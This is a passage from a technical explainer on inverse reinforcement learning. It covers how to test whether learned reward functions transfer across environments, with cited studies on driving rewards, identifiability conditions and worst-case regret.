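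These rewards came from large classes. A linear reward with just the two features of the true HalfCheetah reward, forward speed and action size, couldn't be accurate for fast running but badly wrong for slow running.

The length of training matters too. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeated the test with rewards that its method had corrected. New policies were close to optimal in simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic tasks, but in the glucose task performance got worse when the new policy trained for much longer than the policies used during the correction. The paper recommends training for the same number of steps as those policies. Longer training is a more informative test, though, because a reward that works only when the optimiser stops early is misidentified.

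### A bad reward or a failed optimiser?

When a policy behaves badly, the designer can use the learned reward to score both its behaviour and a clearly better trajectory, such as a human's. If the bad behaviour scores higher, the reward is at fault. Tien and colleagues used this comparison to rule out their optimiser as the cause. If the better trajectory scores higher, the optimiser failed to find it, and the test is not yet evidence about the reward. The designer can also check the optimiser by training it on the true reward, where one is available.

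In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined eight papers whose rewards included hints about how to drive. Only three reported the total reward that the trained policies earned. For the other five, a reader can't easily tell whether frequent collisions came from the reward or from the algorithm.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) measured how much the choice of algorithm matters, using hand-designed rather than learned rewards, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. An agent on a grid has to spend as much time as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. Each reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

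The researchers ranked 5,196 such rewards by how well agents trained with them did at the real task, then repeated the ranking with different settings. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.07 between the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between those for two learning rates. For a smaller set of 107 rewards, tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25 across pairs of algorithms. One reward scored about seven times as high with a discount factor of 0.8 as with 0.99.

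These low correlations don't mean that the correctness of a reward depends on the algorithm. The score adds up performance over the whole of training, so a reward that is slow to learn from gets a low score even if the final policy is perfect. All 107 rewards in the comparison of algorithms had the right optimal policy in easy layouts, so many of the differences must come from how fast or reliably each algorithm learned. Changing the discount factor, however, can change which policy is optimal. Using only one optimiser in a transfer test may therefore lead to choosing the feature set that best suits that optimiser. Running at least two optimisers, or an exact planner in a small environment, reduces this risk.

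Booth and colleagues used an exact planner to check rewards written by 30 people with reinforcement learning experience. They calculated the optimal policy for each reward and tested whether it did as well at the task as the optimal policy for the true reward. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. At least 11 rewards therefore passed in the first layout and failed in the second. Because the planner was exact, errors by a learning algorithm can't explain these failures.

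One participant assigned a reward of 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, 1 for being neither, 0.5 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −0.05 for being both. In the smaller grid, the walk from water to food takes three steps in the easiest layout and nine in the hardest. The agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, so it can eat when it arrives about 73% of the time after three steps and 39% of the time after nine. In the hardest layout, the optimal policy for this reward is to stay by the water and collect 0.5 at every step. The participant could have expressed the true reward with four numbers, so the error was in the weights, and the easiest layout didn't reveal it.

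### Judging behaviour without the true reward

Nobody can compute regret on a real robot, so designers use substitutes such as task success, collisions, supervisor interventions, and ratings from passengers or bystanders. Task success is easy to record but doesn't measure how the robot achieved it. Interventions depend on how nervous the supervisor is, and they prevent anyone from seeing what would have happened without them. Passengers notice harsh braking more readily than a near miss with a cyclist.

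Collisions matter most, but they are too rare to measure well. If a robot completes 100 independent runs without one, the true rate could still be as high as 3% per run at 95% confidence. Near misses and minimum distances provide more information per run, as long as the designer also judges the robot on quantities that the reward leaves out.

Car developers already have another stand-in in the form of scenario tests, which check automatically whether a car does the right thing in a given traffic situation. Fischer, Werling and colleagues, in *Test-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Scenario-Based Testing*, use such tests to fit the cost weights. Each test defines a number $f$ that is positive when the car passes, such as the distance to the car in front minus the required distance. The probability of passing test $i$ with weights $\theta$ is

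$$P(\text{pass}_i\mid\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-f_i(\theta)}}$$

The algorithm proposes random changes to the weights, simulates the drives again, and usually keeps changes that make passing more likely. It also increases the importance of any test the car still fails.

In simulated car-following, Fischer and colleagues chose the weights of a "true" cost by hand and generated tests from the behaviour it produced. The starting weights passed 55% of the tests in 20 validation scenarios, and the learned weights passed all of them. Using real traffic recordings, they then fitted the weights to six tests from three scenarios, and the car passed 24 of 30 tests in 15 other scenarios. They doubt that any weights could pass all 30, because the tests came from human drivers with different styles.

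The perfect score in simulation didn't require correct weights.

| Feature | True weight | Learned weight | Learned ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety distance | 0.010 | 0.0047 | 0.5 |
| Desired speed | 4.0 | 2.15 | 0.5 |
| Acceleration | 0.403 | 0.152 | 0.4 |
| Jerk | 0.009 | 0.200 | 22 |

Halving every weight would leave the best trajectory unchanged, but the jerk weight is 40 to 60 times too large relative to the others. The tests checked only the final speed and the final distance to the car in front, so they were not very sensitive to that weight. The error could matter a lot when a car has to brake abruptly in an emergency. Once the designer uses a test to fit the weights, it no longer measures transfer, and the designer needs new tests.

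Some checks don't require any driving at all. Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks for driving rewards:

- The reward shouldn't include hints about how to drive unless the designer can show that they are safe.
- It should agree with people about which of two trajectories is better, when the answer is obvious.
- Its tolerance for risk should be acceptable to people.
- It shouldn't contain loopholes that a policy can learn to exploit.
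- It shouldn't omit outcomes that matter.
- It shouldn't count the same outcome twice.
- Designers shouldn't tune it by watching how trained agents perform.
- Designers should describe the whole problem, including the discount factor and what ends a drive.

They applied the checks to rewards from 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, and most of the rewards failed the first three. Thirteen papers rewarded driving habits such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. These habits are also popular features in IRL and usually predict human driving well, but a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

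The second and third checks are easy to apply to a linear reward. Suppose a car earns 1 for every kilometre and loses $c$ for a collision. On a 20-kilometre trip, crashing halfway earns $10-c$ and staying parked earns 0, so $c$ must be more than 10 for the reward to prefer parking to crashing. If the car either completes the trip or crashes halfway, driving and parking are equally good when the probability of a crash is

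$$p=\frac{20}{10+c}$$

With $c=100$, the car would set off even if it had an 18% chance of crashing. To make it stay parked when the risk exceeds 1 in 10,000, $c$ must be about 200,000. We can use this calculation to check whether the weight is that large, which we can't tell from demonstrations without collisions.

### Why several environments narrow the possible rewards

Theory explains which environments are worth testing or collecting demonstrations in. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a demonstrator who follows the causal maximum entropy model with noise scale $\lambda$. Even if someone knows the demonstrator's policy $\pi$ exactly, every reward of this form explains it:

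$$r(s,a)=\lambda\ln\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Here $T$ gives the dynamics and $v$ can be any function of the state. This is potential shaping, averaged over the states each action may lead to. With 100 states, $v$ contributes 100 numbers that the demonstrations can't determine.

The last term depends on $T$, so a change that is flat under one set of dynamics usually isn't flat under another. If the same demonstrator acts in two environments, the reward must have this form in both. Rolland and colleagues prove that two environments determine the reward up to a constant exactly when

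$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix}E-\gamma_1T_1 & E-\gamma_2T_2\end{pmatrix}=2|S|-1$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states, $E$ copies each state's value to all of its actions, and the subscripts refer to the environments. In plain terms, adding a constant must be the only change to the reward that is flat in both. The researchers checked this condition in a grid with 100 states, where a demonstrator's moves went astray 40% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other, and it held. Two demonstrators who differ only in how much they discount the future can also be enough.

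A reward can be reused without being fully determined. A reward that fits the first two environments is certain to work in a third if and only if demonstrations from the third would rule out no further rewards. Some rewards can never be fully determined. If the state includes the weather, which no action affects, a bonus for sunny days doesn't change anyone's choices in any environment, so demonstrations can't reveal it. In a windy grid with 400 states, the reward stayed undetermined however many demonstrators Rolland and colleagues added, but the reward learned from four demonstrators transferred to new wind patterns.

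A linear feature set weakens the conditions, because a flat direction matters only if some combination of the features can produce it. In one of Rolland and colleagues' examples, a company decides how much to invest, with 400 states and 20 possible actions. An unrestricted reward has 8,000 values, and two environments don't determine it, since the matrix has rank 552 instead of the required 799. With a reward built from three features (sales, existing capital and new investment), the same two environments determine every weight exactly. This result requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of those three features, as it was in the simulation.

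*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies rewards that change over time, without assuming that the features are known. It looks for the simplest reward that explains the policy. Its algorithm can find the reward with the fewest changes exactly. Finding the one that needs the fewest features is harder, so the paper uses an approximation. In both cases, the extra precision comes from assuming that the true reward is simple.

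### Environments that differ too little

The rank condition either holds or fails, and it assumes perfect knowledge of the demonstrator's policy. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that a reward recovered from environments that satisfy the condition can still be useless. Its example has a good state and a bad state. In the first environment, actions have no effect on the next state. In the second, only one action has an effect, and it is tiny. The two environments satisfy the rank condition, but a reward with the wrong sign explains the demonstrations almost perfectly, because the demonstrator's choices hardly affected the next state. In a third environment, where actions do control the next state, a planner with this reward leaves the good state whenever it reaches it and spends half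 its time in the bad one.

The two-city example shows the same problem with numbers. Suppose we estimate the reward gap between the two routes in each city from the demonstrations, with a standard error of 0.1 for each gap. The time difference is the same in both cities, so subtracting one gap from the other leaves 5 times the hill weight, and the standard error of that weight is about 0.03. If the slower route in city B instead had 1.9 more hills, subtracting would leave 0.1 times the hill weight, and the standard error would be 1.4, which is too large to be useful.

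Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how different two environments are by the angles between their sets of flat directions. Constants are flat everywhere, so the smallest angle is always zero and the second smallest, $\theta_2$, is the one that matters. If the learned reward explains both demonstrators to within an error $\hat\varepsilon$, then its regret in any environment with the same states and actions is at most

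$$\frac{C\,\hat\varepsilon}{\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

Halving a small angle makes this guarantee four times weaker. The constant $C$ can be enormous, so the formula is better for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting regret. A second result is that a reward learned in a single environment transfers well to environments whose flat directions are all nearly the same. In the experiments, one demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds increased the angle, and the learned reward then worked better with a south wind.

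Errors in the first environment also carry over to the next. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) reduce this effect in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by solving for the reward and the new policy together instead of one after the other. That may be a better way to build the final policy, but freezing the reward first makes a test of the feature set easier to interpret.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to choosing environments for linear rewards. It splits regret in a new environment into two parts. One part shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from weights that matter in the new environment but are flat in all the available ones, so more demonstrations from those environments cannot reduce it. The paper's algorithm takes the next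 demonstration from the environment whose curvature matrix adds the most in the directions that are still uncertain.

They tested this on randomly generated problems with 20 states, collecting 100 demonstrations from up to ten training environments. The table shows the highest regret across 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100. In the "evenly different" sets, all the training environments differed a lot from one another, while the "mixed" sets also included some that were nearly alike.

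| Method | Evenly different | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, environments chosen by the algorithm | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, environments in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the demonstrator, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

With demonstrations from only one environment, learning a reward worked worse than copying the demonstrator's actions. The usual argument for IRL, that rewards transfer and copied actions don't, held here only when the demonstrations came from varied environments. These problems used a separate feature for every state and action, so a shorter feature list might have done better with demonstrations from one environment.

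In another test with 100 mazes, the algorithm often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. The demonstrator wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that none of the non-goal squares was better than the others. An environment can therefore be informative even if nobody can complete the task in it.

### When no other environment is available

A designer may have no way to collect demonstrations in other environments. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) narrow the possible rewards by using several imperfect demonstrators in the same environment. Each demonstrator has a stated limit on how far from optimal its behaviour could be. Adding a demonstrator is certain to rule out more rewards if it does enough that the others never did and its limit is low enough. But if the stated limit is too low, the method may rule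 out the true reward.

In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) accept that several rewards remain possible and choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret across them. In the two-city example with non-negative weights, the rewards that fit city A range from time only to hills only. In city B, the faster route is better by 2 units if only time matters and worse by 3 if only hills matter. Always taking the faster route could therefore lose 3 units per trip, and always taking the slower one could lose 2. Taking the faster route 40% of the time loses at most 1.2 units per trip on average.

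If drivers care only about time, this policy still wastes an average of 2.4 minutes per trip. But unlike an ordinary transfer test, the calculation can be done before anyone drives in city B, and it shows how much harm the ambiguity can do. It covers only rewards in the chosen class, so the real loss could be larger if drivers have a preference that the features can't express.

### How far a pass can be trusted

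A wrong reward can produce good policies in more than one environment. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained a reward network on a grid where the goal appeared at random in one of two corners. The learned rewards differed substantially from the true ones, but policies trained on either did almost equally well, both in that grid and in a second one with two goals. If the grid had contained an object that destroys the goal, however, the learned reward would have led an agent towards it.

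If a reward passes in ten environments drawn at random from those where the robot will work, it could still fail in up to about a quarter of all such environments, at 95% confidence. The ten results don't put any limit on failures in other kinds of places.

As with held-out demonstrations, testing many candidates makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose 20 feature sets each lead to good behaviour in 80% of environments, and the designer tests them all in the same ten. If their results are independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one passes all ten. Choosing that one and reporting a perfect record would be a form of the trial-and-error design Knox and colleagues warn against. The designer should set aside some environments, and preferably one optimiser, for a final test of the chosen set.

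Averages can also favour a larger reward class for the wrong reason. Suppose a longer feature list saves a minute on most trips but sends the car the wrong way up a slip road in 1 environment in 200. A test in 100 random environments has a 61% chance of missing that failure and showing only the time savings. Google's tests of regional models measured the average accuracy in each region, which could hide a few very bad routes. Searching for the environments where each candidate behaves worst is more likely to find such failures, but it doesn't measure how well the car usually drives.
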